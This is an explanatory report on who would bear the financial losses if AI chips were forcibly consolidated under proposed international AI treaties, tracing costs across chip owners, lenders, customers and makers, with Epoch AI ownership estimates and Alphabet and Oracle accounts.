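# Who bears the losses if AI chips are forcibly consolidated

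## What forced consolidation requires and how a loss passes between firms

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind modern artificial intelligence. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, either to train new models or to run finished ones for users, which is called inference. The most advanced models need a great many chips, and very few firms can make the chips, so people who want to slow or stop AI development often propose to do it through the hardware. Some of these proposals include forced consolidation, which is a legal duty to place AI chips in monitored facilities, move them there, or give them up. No agreement of this kind is in force.

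Who would bear the losses from forced consolidation depends partly on the wording of the rule, since barring a chip from training models leaves it with some value and destroying it does not. It also depends on contracts, because the firm that owns a chip is often not the firm that uses it, and a bank or bond investor may have lent most of the purchase price.

### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text, with fifteen articles and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and hold vetoes over its decisions, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the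 inspections. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist and that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but they do not estimate those costs.

Article V applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, a well-funded university lab's cluster is about this size, and a single GB200 NVL72, one of Nvidia's larger servers, exceeds it. The rule would exempt hobbyists but cover practically every commercial AI data centre.

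Article IV limits how much training the chips may do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴, while a data centre with 100,000 of them reaches 10²⁴ in under three hours. For the largest sites, the limit amounts to a ban on frontier training. Some models of 2025 already exceeded it, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

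Running existing models stays legal. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024) had earlier suggested that inspectors could keep permitted work separate from forbidden work by capping the data that flows in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. The cap would leave enough bandwidth for the text of a model's answers, but too little for the updates that chips exchange when many groups train one model together. Scher and Thiergart think this is likely feasible with minor changes to existing technology. Article VII of the agreement allows such caps, as well as limits on a chip's speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision. Some of these limits would presumably slow down the legal work too.

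Article VII also has a harsher provision, under which operators must switch off their chips if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used. Inspectors then check that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues think robust monitoring built into the chips is another two to five years away, and they estimate that an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. A chip that stays off for most of its life has lost most of its value, even if nobody destroys it. On-site inspectors can monitor use in the meantime, so a long shutdown is a fallback.

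Most AI chips would probably stay in place under the consolidation that Scher and colleagues propose. A relatively small number of facilities hold the vast majority of chips, and the proposal would let large data centres and their chips "remain where they are, under private ownership", provided that inspectors can monitor them. Under the implementation appendix, sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become monitored facilities, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 must move into a manageable number of secure ones. Owners who have to move their chips keep title to them and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The appendix has no explicit rule for sites between 1,000 and 10,000, though any facility that nobody can adequately secure must transfer its chips to another, and the technical body may ask a state to consolidate further. MIRI's shorter summary does not mention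 that most chips could stay in place, so someone who has read only the summary could easily expect all of them to move.

Article V gives states 120 days to locate, register and consolidate every covered cluster. The appendix has a staged version in which monitoring reaches sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, with up to two years for the smallest. The two schedules are not fully consistent, but under either one most of the world's chips come under the limits almost at once. Beyond whatever warning the negotiations gave them, firms would have very little time to rewrite contracts that may run for years.

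Article VI would require inspectors to follow each new chip from fabrication to installation, and would halt production at any plant where they cannot. Sales would normally be allowed between member states but not to other countries. The two leading powers could also cap annual production at a level that allows "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". Article VIII would also restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which matters a good deal to chipmakers. Scher and colleagues name a complete ban on new AI chips as an alternative if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures prove infeasible, but they prefer that production continue because of the chips' benefits.

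They considered destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the time a rule-breaker needs to rebuild, but did not think the gain clearly worth the cost. The agreement still provides for destroying or disabling chips in narrower cases. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify that it no longer exists, and its owner may not sell the parts without permission. A state that breaks the agreement may have to surrender hardware, and other states may seize or disable chips as a last resort. A state that withdraws must either send its covered clusters abroad into approved control or make them permanently inoperable.

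The text says little about compensation. According to the appendix, governments "may offer" it by buying chips outright or by subsidising the electricity of owners who move theirs, and they may buy broken chips at a reduced price. The commentary on Article V adds that the United States might use the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays for it. That clause fits a seizure much better than it fits what the agreement would do to most chips, which is to leave them with their owners and forbid their most demanding use. It is an open question whether an American court would treat such a limit as a taking, and the articles contain no promise of money for lost training revenue.

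*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It uses the same threshold of 16 H100-equivalents as the MIRI agreement, the same 120-day period and the same training limits. The threshold is twice what the book itself calls clearly safe. A new international agency under a council of fifteen states would handle monitoring, whereas the MIRI agreement relies on the American and Chinese governments. The main difference for chipmakers is that the book's treaty has no annual production cap. Its research restrictions are broader, however, and cover methods that make AI more efficient to deploy or use. According to its commentary, gathering chips together would make it easier to "destroy" them if a state persists in violations, while Scher and colleagues write "disable" in theirs.

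### Four rules

For the purpose of tracing losses, these provisions and their stricter variants reduce to four rules.

| Rule | What happens to the chips | Place in the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in place | They stay where they are, in private ownership, and inspectors limit their use | The main rule for large data centres |
| Relocation | They move to a monitored facility, and the owner uses them remotely | The rule for clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents and for sites that nobody can secure |
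| Build-out halt | Existing chips keep running, but purchases of new chips largely stop | Not a term of the agreement; a likely consequence, or a stricter variant if states ban production |
| Destruction | They go permanently out of use under inspection | Only for broken or surplus chips, enforcement and withdrawal |

The build-out halt is the least certain of these. It is an inference from the bans on training larger models and designing better chips, which would remove two of the main reasons to keep buying chips. People would still use the existing models, and if that use kept growing, firms would need more hardware to serve it. Purchases might fall by half or by nine tenths, and it is impossible to tell which from the text of the agreement. Monitoring alone need not cause a halt. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) outlines a rival plan under which the United States and China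 would track 98.5% of chips at audited sites while AI development continues to scale up rapidly into the early 2030s.

The rules can also apply together. The MIRI agreement as written would require monitoring most chips where they are and relocating some, and new orders might fall as a result.

### Who has money in a chip

Several firms can have a financial stake in a single chip in a data centre. Its owner wants to earn back what it paid. Its user, who may be the owner or a customer, pays to run models on it and earns money from those models. A lender may have financed the purchase and expects repayment on fixed dates. The maker has already been paid for this chip and hopes to sell the next one. Each firm's shareholders get whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. Counting both a firm's loss and its shareholders' loss would count the same money twice. If a chipmaker loses a dollar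 of profit and a pension fund's shares in it fall by a dollar, the total loss is one dollar.

For any firm in the chain, the loss from a rule is

**asset value lost + income lost − payments it no longer owes**

Because a chip is worth roughly what it will earn, the first two terms could count the same loss twice. Asset value lost therefore covers only the part of the purchase price that the firm will now never get back, and income lost covers what the firm would have earned beyond the purchase price. (Accountants record something similar to the first term as an impairment, a charge for an asset worth less than its value in the company's books.) Only the second and third terms apply to a customer that owns no chips. Any new cost that a rule creates, such as the cost of moving servers, adds to the loss.

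Within the owner's firm, shareholders lose before lenders, because lenders have a fixed claim and shareholders own only what is left after it is paid. A lender to a single-purpose company that owns nothing but chips starts to lose as soon as the shareholders' stake is gone. A lender to a large company with other businesses is much safer, because profits from those businesses also back the debt. Lenders can still have paper losses earlier, because bond prices fall when default becomes more likely, even if the company ends up paying in full.

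### A $100 chip

This example uses invented numbers and ignores interest, tax, electricity and the passage of time. A company buys a chip for $100, using $70 of borrowed money and $30 from its shareholders, and owns nothing else. It rents the chip to a customer on a fixed contract worth $120 over the chip's life. The customer expects to earn $150 with it. If all goes well, the lender gets its $70 back, the shareholders get $50 (their $30 and a profit of $20), and the customer keeps $30.

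Now suppose a government imposes monitoring in place. The customer can no longer train models on the chip, and the work that remains legal brings in $90 instead of $150. Suppose first that the contract lets the customer leave, and the customer uses that right to bargain the rent down to $80. The owner loses $40, which consists of its $20 profit and $20 of the purchase price that it will never recover. The shareholders bear all of that loss, so their $50 shrinks to $10, while the lender still gets its $70. The customer loses $60 of income but owes $40 less in rent, so it is down $20.

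Debt makes the shareholders' proportional loss larger. If they had paid for the whole chip themselves, they would have expected $120 and lost $40, or a third of it. With $70 borrowed, they expected only $50 after repaying the debt, so the same $40 loss is four fifths of their expected return.

Relocation has the same effect on use and adds the cost of the move, say $10, including any rent still due on the emptied building. That raises the owner's loss to $50, which equals the shareholders' stake, so any further loss would fall on the lender.

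If the chips are destroyed without compensation, the owner loses the full $120, of which the shareholders bear $50 and the lender $70. The customer loses $150 of income but owes no rent, so its net loss is $30.

A build-out halt doesn't apply to this chip, and its owner might even gain, since no newer, cheaper chip will undercut it. The losses come from the next chip, which nobody orders. If that chip would have sold for $100 and cost the maker $40 to produce, the maker loses $60. If the maker has already promised the $40 to its own suppliers and cannot get out of it, the maker loses the whole $100. The company that would have bought the chip gives up its $20 profit, and the customer that would have rented it gives up $30.

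The picture changes a great deal if the customer has to keep paying the original $120 whatever happens.

| Loss on the existing chip | Shareholders of the owner | Lender | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in place, rent renegotiated | $40 | $0 | $20 |
| Monitoring in place, customer must pay | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| Relocation, rent renegotiated | $50 | $0 | $20 |
| Relocation, customer must pay | $10 | $0 | $60 |
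| Build-out halt, either contract | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Destruction, customer released | $50 | $70 | $30 |
| Destruction, customer must pay | $0 | $0 | $150 |

The contract determines who bears the loss but does not change the total, which is $60 for monitoring in place, $70 for relocation and $150 for destruction under either version.

The "must pay" rows are more realistic under some rules than others. A take-or-pay contract obliges the customer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the service. Under monitoring in place, the owner can still supply the service but the customer has less use for it, which is close to the situation such contracts are meant to cover. After destruction, the owner has nothing to supply, so the customer would have a strong argument for not paying. The outcome depends on the wording of the contract.

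A contract also protects the owner only as far as the customer can pay. In the case of destruction with a binding contract, if the customer has $40 in the bank and no other business, it pays the $40 and fails. Its shareholders lose $70, counting the $30 profit they expected. The owner is $80 short, which wipes out its shareholders' $50 and costs the lender $30. The contract had moved the whole loss to the customer, but more than half of it falls back on the owner's shareholders and lender.

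Compensation reduces the owner's loss by an amount that depends on when the chip is valued. If the government destroys the chip, releases the customer and pays the owner the original $100, the lender loses nothing and the shareholders lose only their $20 profit. If a training ban has already reduced the chip's value to $80, and the government pays the market price on the day of destruction, the shareholders lose $40. The customer gets nothing in either case because it never owned the chip.

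## Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

There is no public register of AI chips. The best available figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world total to five American companies known as hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, mostly use chips that belong to someone else.

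### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch estimates how many chips of each type have been sold by dividing the revenue that chip designers report by estimated prices. It converts these counts to H100-equivalents using each chip's rated 8-bit operations per second, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. It then estimates how many chips each owner has, which takes more guesswork.

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI computing power. It says that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not say how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides the revenue among customers using analysts' estimates, such as Bloomberg's, which put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's revenue and Meta at 9.3%. It then compares the result with each company's capital expenditure, which for these companies is mostly spending on chips and data centres. If Meta had kept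 its 2024 share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, about 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025. Epoch thought that was implausible during an AI boom and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

The evidence is better for CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. Neoclouds are younger companies, usually with heavy debt, whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave reported 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Using that figure and the power each type of chip needs, Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation, or 852,000 including chips it had probably bought but not yet installed.

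Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Epoch AI has also revised its estimates. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36%, after changing its assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to newer ones. Two months later it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, because Amazon had disclosed its volumes. Errors of this size would probably not change Alphabet's first place, but they might change the order of the companies behind it.

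### The owners

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The shares in the table are Epoch's estimates for each owner divided by the rounded total of 20 million.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
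|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 34% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies | 1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

The five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The rise may have slowed since. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia reported that its other customers were growing faster.

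Alphabet leads because it designs its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). They make up about 3.7 million (90% range 3.1 to 4.5 million) of its 5 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia chips make up the rest. Through 2025 Alphabet owned every TPU and rented some out through its cloud business, but the frontier lab Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth to own.

Neoclouds' combined share is uncertain. Epoch thinks dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in the "everyone else" row. If so, neoclouds, including CoreWeave, held at least an eighth of the world total. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so the others must be very numerous, or many must be outside those regions.

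The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates those at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, which would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%. A separate estimate from customs records, listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, is that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The 10% fits Epoch's range, but it counts chips by location rather than by owner.

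All of these shares are nearly a year old, and the stock has grown a great deal since. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million H100-equivalents. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total stock would have reached nearly 40 million by the end of September 2026. Shipments of TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, which gives this extrapolation some support.

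### How concentrated ownership is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all owners' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 if one owner holds everything and 100 if a hundred owners hold equal shares. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to large owners.

The calculation needs separate figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Shares of 17%, 12% and 5% roughly fit Epoch's estimates of what they bought from Nvidia and AMD and of the chips Amazon designed for itself. If the Chinese companies and "everyone else" are many small owners who add almost nothing, the index is

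**25² + 17² + 12² + 12² + 5² + 4² + 3² ≈ 1,250**

Eight owners of equal size would give the same concentration index. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, and chip ownership is well below that. The assumed split between Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matters little, since equal shares would lower the index only to about 1,180. The uncertainty in Alphabet's share matters more, because its 90% range of about 21% to 29% of the total moves the index by roughly 200 in either direction.

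### The users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier labs had for research, training and serving their users.

| Lab, December 2025 | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Alphabet |
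| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Alphabet |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | xAI |

The median estimates of the five labs' use add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the running stock if chips take one quarter to install, and about half if they take two. Epoch thinks the five labs probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly 3 million H100-equivalents, more than Meta owned, but almost all of those chips belonged to other companies.

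The figures for users are less certain than those for owners. The OpenAI estimate is based on the company's own statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. For Anthropic, Epoch relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that its competitor had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) offers several possible explanations for the mismatch, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but does not settle on one.

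Many of the hyperscalers' chips serve purposes largely unrelated to their own frontier models. Of Alphabet's 5 million H100-equivalents, about 3.4 million were running at the end of 2025. Alphabet's finance chief said around half of its machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud that year. This half includes chips that Google rents to outside customers such as Anthropic and chips that run Gemini models for businesses. The other half supports DeepMind's research and Google's consumer products, from search to advertising. Epoch estimates that DeepMind used about 46% of the running chips across both halves, but the figure could be between a third and two thirds.

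Meta has no cloud business. Epoch estimates that Meta uses perhaps half of its chips for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. Meta does not publish the split, and Epoch calls its estimate "vibe-sy".

Recommendation systems are now large models too, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. Five thousand H100s would pass the MIRI agreement's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in two or three days. Unless states exempted recommendation systems, the ceiling could affect Meta's advertising business as well as its frontier lab.

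The gap between owning and using chips has widened in 2026. xAI, which had been the one large independent lab that owned most of the chips it used, has agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic. Demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is also growing faster than the total supply. Epoch works through a simple case in which the two start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years. If anything like that happens, the owners' rental income will depend increasingly on two customers whose main activity a training ban would forbid.

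### How many chips could be moved

No one knows how many of the world's AI chips are in clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would have to move under the MIRI agreement.

A cluster below that limit is tiny by commercial standards. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks holds 72 chips and counts as about 180 H100-equivalents, so at most five racks fit under the limit. According to its documentation, Epoch finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Five racks in an ordinary building would rarely show up in any of these.

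The data centers Epoch AI has mapped are large. In September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. The database has since grown to 99 sites, which average about 160 megawatts each. The agreement's threshold for a monitored facility is 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need only about 10 to 15 megawatts. Nearly all the mapped sites are therefore large enough for their chips to stay where they are, and many of the hyperscalers' unmapped sites presumably are too.

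Most of the small clusters are probably in the "everyone else" row, which holds 17% of the total. But much of that row must be in larger sites. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 24,000 H100s at the neocloud Voltage Park, for instance, as well as public research machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, a size for which the agreement has no explicit rule. A reasonable guess is that the clusters that would have to move hold a few per cent of the world's AI chips, though the hyperscalers may have small sites that nobody outside the companies has counted.

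Even if only a few per cent of the chips had to move, many owners would be affected. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill more than 200 clusters of the largest size that would have to move. Most of the clusters would be far smaller, since the agreement covers anything above 16 H100s. Relocation could affect most of the owners even if it made up a small part of the total loss.

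### Why losses would not follow ownership

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* advises against using its figures to judge companies' financial assets. Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas with about a million H100-equivalents, shows why. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips there, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Epoch counts every chip as Oracle's. If a government banned training, Oracle's loss would depend on whether OpenAI had to keep paying, and Oracle might still owe rent on the site.

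Counting chips by owner also leaves out lenders, even though a company may have pledged its chips as collateral. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, worked with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic. The first $35 billion, for Anthropic, closed in June 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The count also leaves out Nvidia, except for its unsold inventory, although a halt to the build-out would hit Nvidia's sales first.

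The cost of an H100-equivalent also varies. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs Google 44% less per hour to buy and run than an Nvidia GB200 with similar computing power. Alphabet owns a quarter of the world's computing power, but it therefore probably spent much less than a quarter of what all owners have spent.

An owner's losses also depend on the age of its chips. The world's stock roughly tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that a chip will probably last three to six years. An owner that bought chips in 2023 may have earned back most of the price by now, while one that bought them last month has earned back almost nothing. But newer chips would probably hold their value better under a training ban, because they are especially good at work that would stay legal, such as running AI agents.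 Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power measured in 8-bit operations, the basis of the H100-equivalent, grew only 2.6-fold.

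## Hyperscalers: Alphabet and Oracle compared

Alphabet and Oracle both own huge numbers of AI chips, and both now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Alphabet can pay for most of its chips out of advertising profits. Oracle, a business-software company, builds data centres for a small number of AI customers with money from lenders, new shareholders and the customers themselves. A rule that made AI chips less valuable would probably cost Alphabet more dollars, but Oracle has much less other income to absorb a loss.

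### The two sets of accounts

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex. Rijo (2026) gives the figures for Alphabet's latest quarter in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and Oracle (2026) published its own in September. Oracle's capex in the table is its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow.

| | Alphabet, July to September 2026 | Oracle, June to August 2026 |
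|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Cash from operations | $42.3 billion | $23 billion |
| Capex | $51.4 billion | about $28 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1 billion | −$5 billion |
| New shares sold | $12.4 billion | $20 billion |
| Revenue from other businesses | $96.3 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Contract backlog | $567.7 billion | $664 billion |

Alphabet spent 40 cents on capex for every dollar of revenue, and Oracle spent about $1.45. Both plan to spend more. Alphabet expects capex of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Oracle plans $90–95 billion for the year to May 2027, of which it expects to pay no more than $70 billion net (龙, *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's September call with analysts).

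The small gap between the two free cash flow figures is misleading. Oracle's $23 billion from operations includes money customers paid in advance, as AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* notes, and is unusual for one quarter. In the whole previous fiscal year, Oracle took in $32 billion from operations and had a free cash flow of −$23.7 billion.

Alphabet had about $100 billion of long-term debt at the end of June, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and sold another $28.7 billion of notes over the next three months. At the end of June it also held $242 billion of cash and securities, though a third of that was SpaceX stock that it could not yet freely sell. Oracle already owed more than $100 billion at the end of 2025, at least as much as Alphabet owed in June, with less than a sixth of Alphabet's revenue.

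For Alphabet, the "other businesses" row covers the Google Services segment, which includes search, YouTube and subscriptions. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts search and related advertising at $63.35 billion of the segment's $96.3 billion. For Oracle, the row covers everything except renting out computing infrastructure, so mostly business applications and support for older software. These businesses bring in about three quarters of Alphabet's revenue and three fifths of Oracle's. The companies differ more relative to capex, with Alphabet's other revenue nearly twice its capex and Oracle's less than half.

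Google Services also uses AI chips, because its search engine and advertising systems run partly on TPUs. The $96.3 billion is therefore an upper limit on what would remain if the chips disappeared. Oracle's accounting software and databases depend much less on AI chips.

The backlogs are similar in size, but Alphabet's equals a little over one year of revenue at the current rate, while Oracle's is more than seven times the $90 billion in revenue it forecasts for this fiscal year. Oracle's expected future business, unlike Alphabet's, consists mostly of orders it has yet to fill.

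### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The other three hyperscalers fall between Alphabet and Oracle in the number of chips they own, and each has a large business besides AI. The shares below are the rough estimates used earlier to measure how concentrated ownership is.

| Company | Share of AI chips, end of 2025 | Frontier labs that use its chips | Main other business | What its backlog covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
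| Alphabet | 25% | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Advertising | Almost entirely cloud contracts, of any length |
| Microsoft | 17% | OpenAI | Business software | Business customers' contracts for software as well as cloud |
| Amazon | 12% | Anthropic | Retail and ordinary cloud services | Mostly cloud contracts with an original term above one year |
| Meta | 12% | Its own | Advertising | No comparable figure, since it has no cloud business |
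| Oracle | 5% | OpenAI | Business software | Contracts across the whole company |

The companies define backlog differently, so ranking them by it would be a mistake. Microsoft's figure includes three-year subscriptions to office software as well as contracts for AI chips, although a training ban would hardly affect the subscriptions. Alphabet leaves out contracts that the customer can cancel. At the start of 2026 it began to count contracts of a year or less, so its older figures are not quite comparable with the new ones.

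Unlike Alphabet and Oracle, Meta has no tenant who might fail to pay, but it also has no contract that would pass its losses on to anyone else. Its shareholders would bear the whole loss if its chips became less useful.

### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

Alphabet does not name the customers in its backlog, but part of it can be identified from the October filing. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns less than half, accounts for $16.8 billion, or 3% of the total. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google on a large scale and must account for a good deal more, but Alphabet's accounts do not show how much.

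Microsoft has been more open. In January 2026 it disclosed that about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI. These figures are now almost a year old.

Oracle's releases do not give OpenAI's share of the backlog, but past changes in the backlog help to estimate it. The backlog stood at $138 billion at the end of May 2025. *Strong Cloud and Infrastructure growth, while RPO explodes over 350% for Oracle* reports that it reached $455 billion three months later, after Oracle signed four contracts with three customers. Press reports at the time put OpenAI's contract alone at about $300 billion over roughly five years. If nearly all of that is still outstanding, it makes up about 45% of today's $664 billion. The share could be higher, because the backlog has since grown by $209 billion and some of the newer contracts may also be with OpenAI.

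Microsoft and Oracle may therefore depend on OpenAI for a similar share of their backlogs, but losing OpenAI would hurt Oracle far more. Spread over five years, $300 billion is $60 billion a year, two thirds of the revenue Oracle expects from all its customers this year. Microsoft could remain one of the world's most profitable companies without OpenAI, while Oracle would be left with far more data centre capacity than its other customers have ever needed.

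The dependence already exists in physical infrastructure at Stargate Abilene, the Texas data centre that OpenAI uses. Six of its eight buildings were in use by September, according to 龙, and Oracle delivered 131,000 chips there in a single quarter. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model at the site. A training run of that kind would almost certainly be illegal under the MIRI agreement's ceiling.

When analysts on the September call asked about possible delays at two other sites, Oracle's management answered that its risk was not concentrated, since its data centres are spread across the United States and the world. That is a reasonable answer about construction delays, but it doesn't help much with a training ban, which could affect many sites at once if the same customer rents most of them.

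Oracle has, however, moved part of the risk to its customers. In June 2026 it reported that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts. Most of the contracts it has signed since then work the same way. If a government destroyed chips that a customer had bought and placed in Oracle's building, the customer would lose the chips and Oracle would lose only the income from running them. It is less clear who would bear the loss if the customer had prepaid. Oracle has the cash but still owes years of service, and the customer may want a refund if Oracle cannot provide that service. Whether the customer would get one depends on contracts that neither side has published.

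### What the accounts would record

When a company buys a server, it subtracts an equal part of the price from its profit each year over the server's assumed useful life, which is usually five or six years for large cloud companies. This yearly charge is called depreciation. The server's book value is its price minus the depreciation charged so far.

Buying equipment reduces free cash flow by the full price when the company pays, but reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. Alphabet's capex last quarter was six times its depreciation of $8.4 billion, so most of its recent spending on chips and buildings has yet to reduce its reported profit. Assets do not depreciate until they are in use, and at the end of June Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in use, including unfinished buildings.

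If something happens that might make the equipment worth less, such as a new law restricting its use, American accounting rules require the owner to test for impairment. The company adds up the future cash it expects from the assets, without discounting for time. If the total is below the book value, the company must write the assets down to their fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay today. Otherwise, it takes no charge.

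Suppose a company buys a fleet of servers for $6 billion and depreciates it over six years at $1 billion a year. The fleet earns $1.5 billion a year after running costs. A government intervenes after two years, when the fleet has a book value of $4 billion and should earn another $6 billion. The table assumes buyers discount future income by 10% a year.

| Event after two years | Future earnings | Accounting charge | Earnings lost |
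|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Limits on use cut earnings to $1.1 billion a year | $4.4 billion | $0 | $1.6 billion |
| Limits on use cut earnings to $0.9 billion a year | $3.6 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Destruction without compensation | $0 | $4.0 billion | $6.0 billion |

If the servers are destroyed, the company records a charge equal to their full book value. No cash leaves the company that day, because it paid for the servers two years earlier, but it loses $6 billion of future earnings and may still owe the lenders who financed the purchase. If a government paid the book value as compensation, the company would still be $2 billion short.

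In the second row, the company loses more than a quarter of its expected earnings and records no charge. In real accounts, even larger losses could go unrecorded, because companies run the impairment test on groups of assets that earn money together. If a company's AI servers are in the same group as a very profitable search engine, the group's earnings may exceed its book value by so much that no realistic limit on training would trigger a charge. Monitoring could therefore cause large losses that appear only as lower profits than expected over several years, and never as an impairment.

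There is also evidence that old chips are worth more than their book value. Oracle's management said that every chip whose contract came up for renewal in the June-to-August quarter was rented out again at 20% above its original rate, and that most of these chips were at least four years old. On a six-year schedule, a four-year-old chip has a book value of a third of its purchase price. The sample covers only contracts that expired in one quarter, during a shortage, and Oracle has an interest in showing that its assets last. Still, if chips like these were destroyed, the accounting charge would be much smaller than the lost income.

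Alphabet does not publish the book value of its servers. Its June filing shows that servers and network equipment in use had cost about $148 billion, and that accumulated depreciation on all of Alphabet's property was $106 billion. Some of that depreciation is on other property, so the book value of the servers and network equipment must be between $42 billion and $148 billion. Many of these machines are ordinary servers that no AI treaty would cover. Alphabet's operating income is about $40 billion a quarter, so writing off all of its AI chips in use would probably cost it less than a year's operating income.

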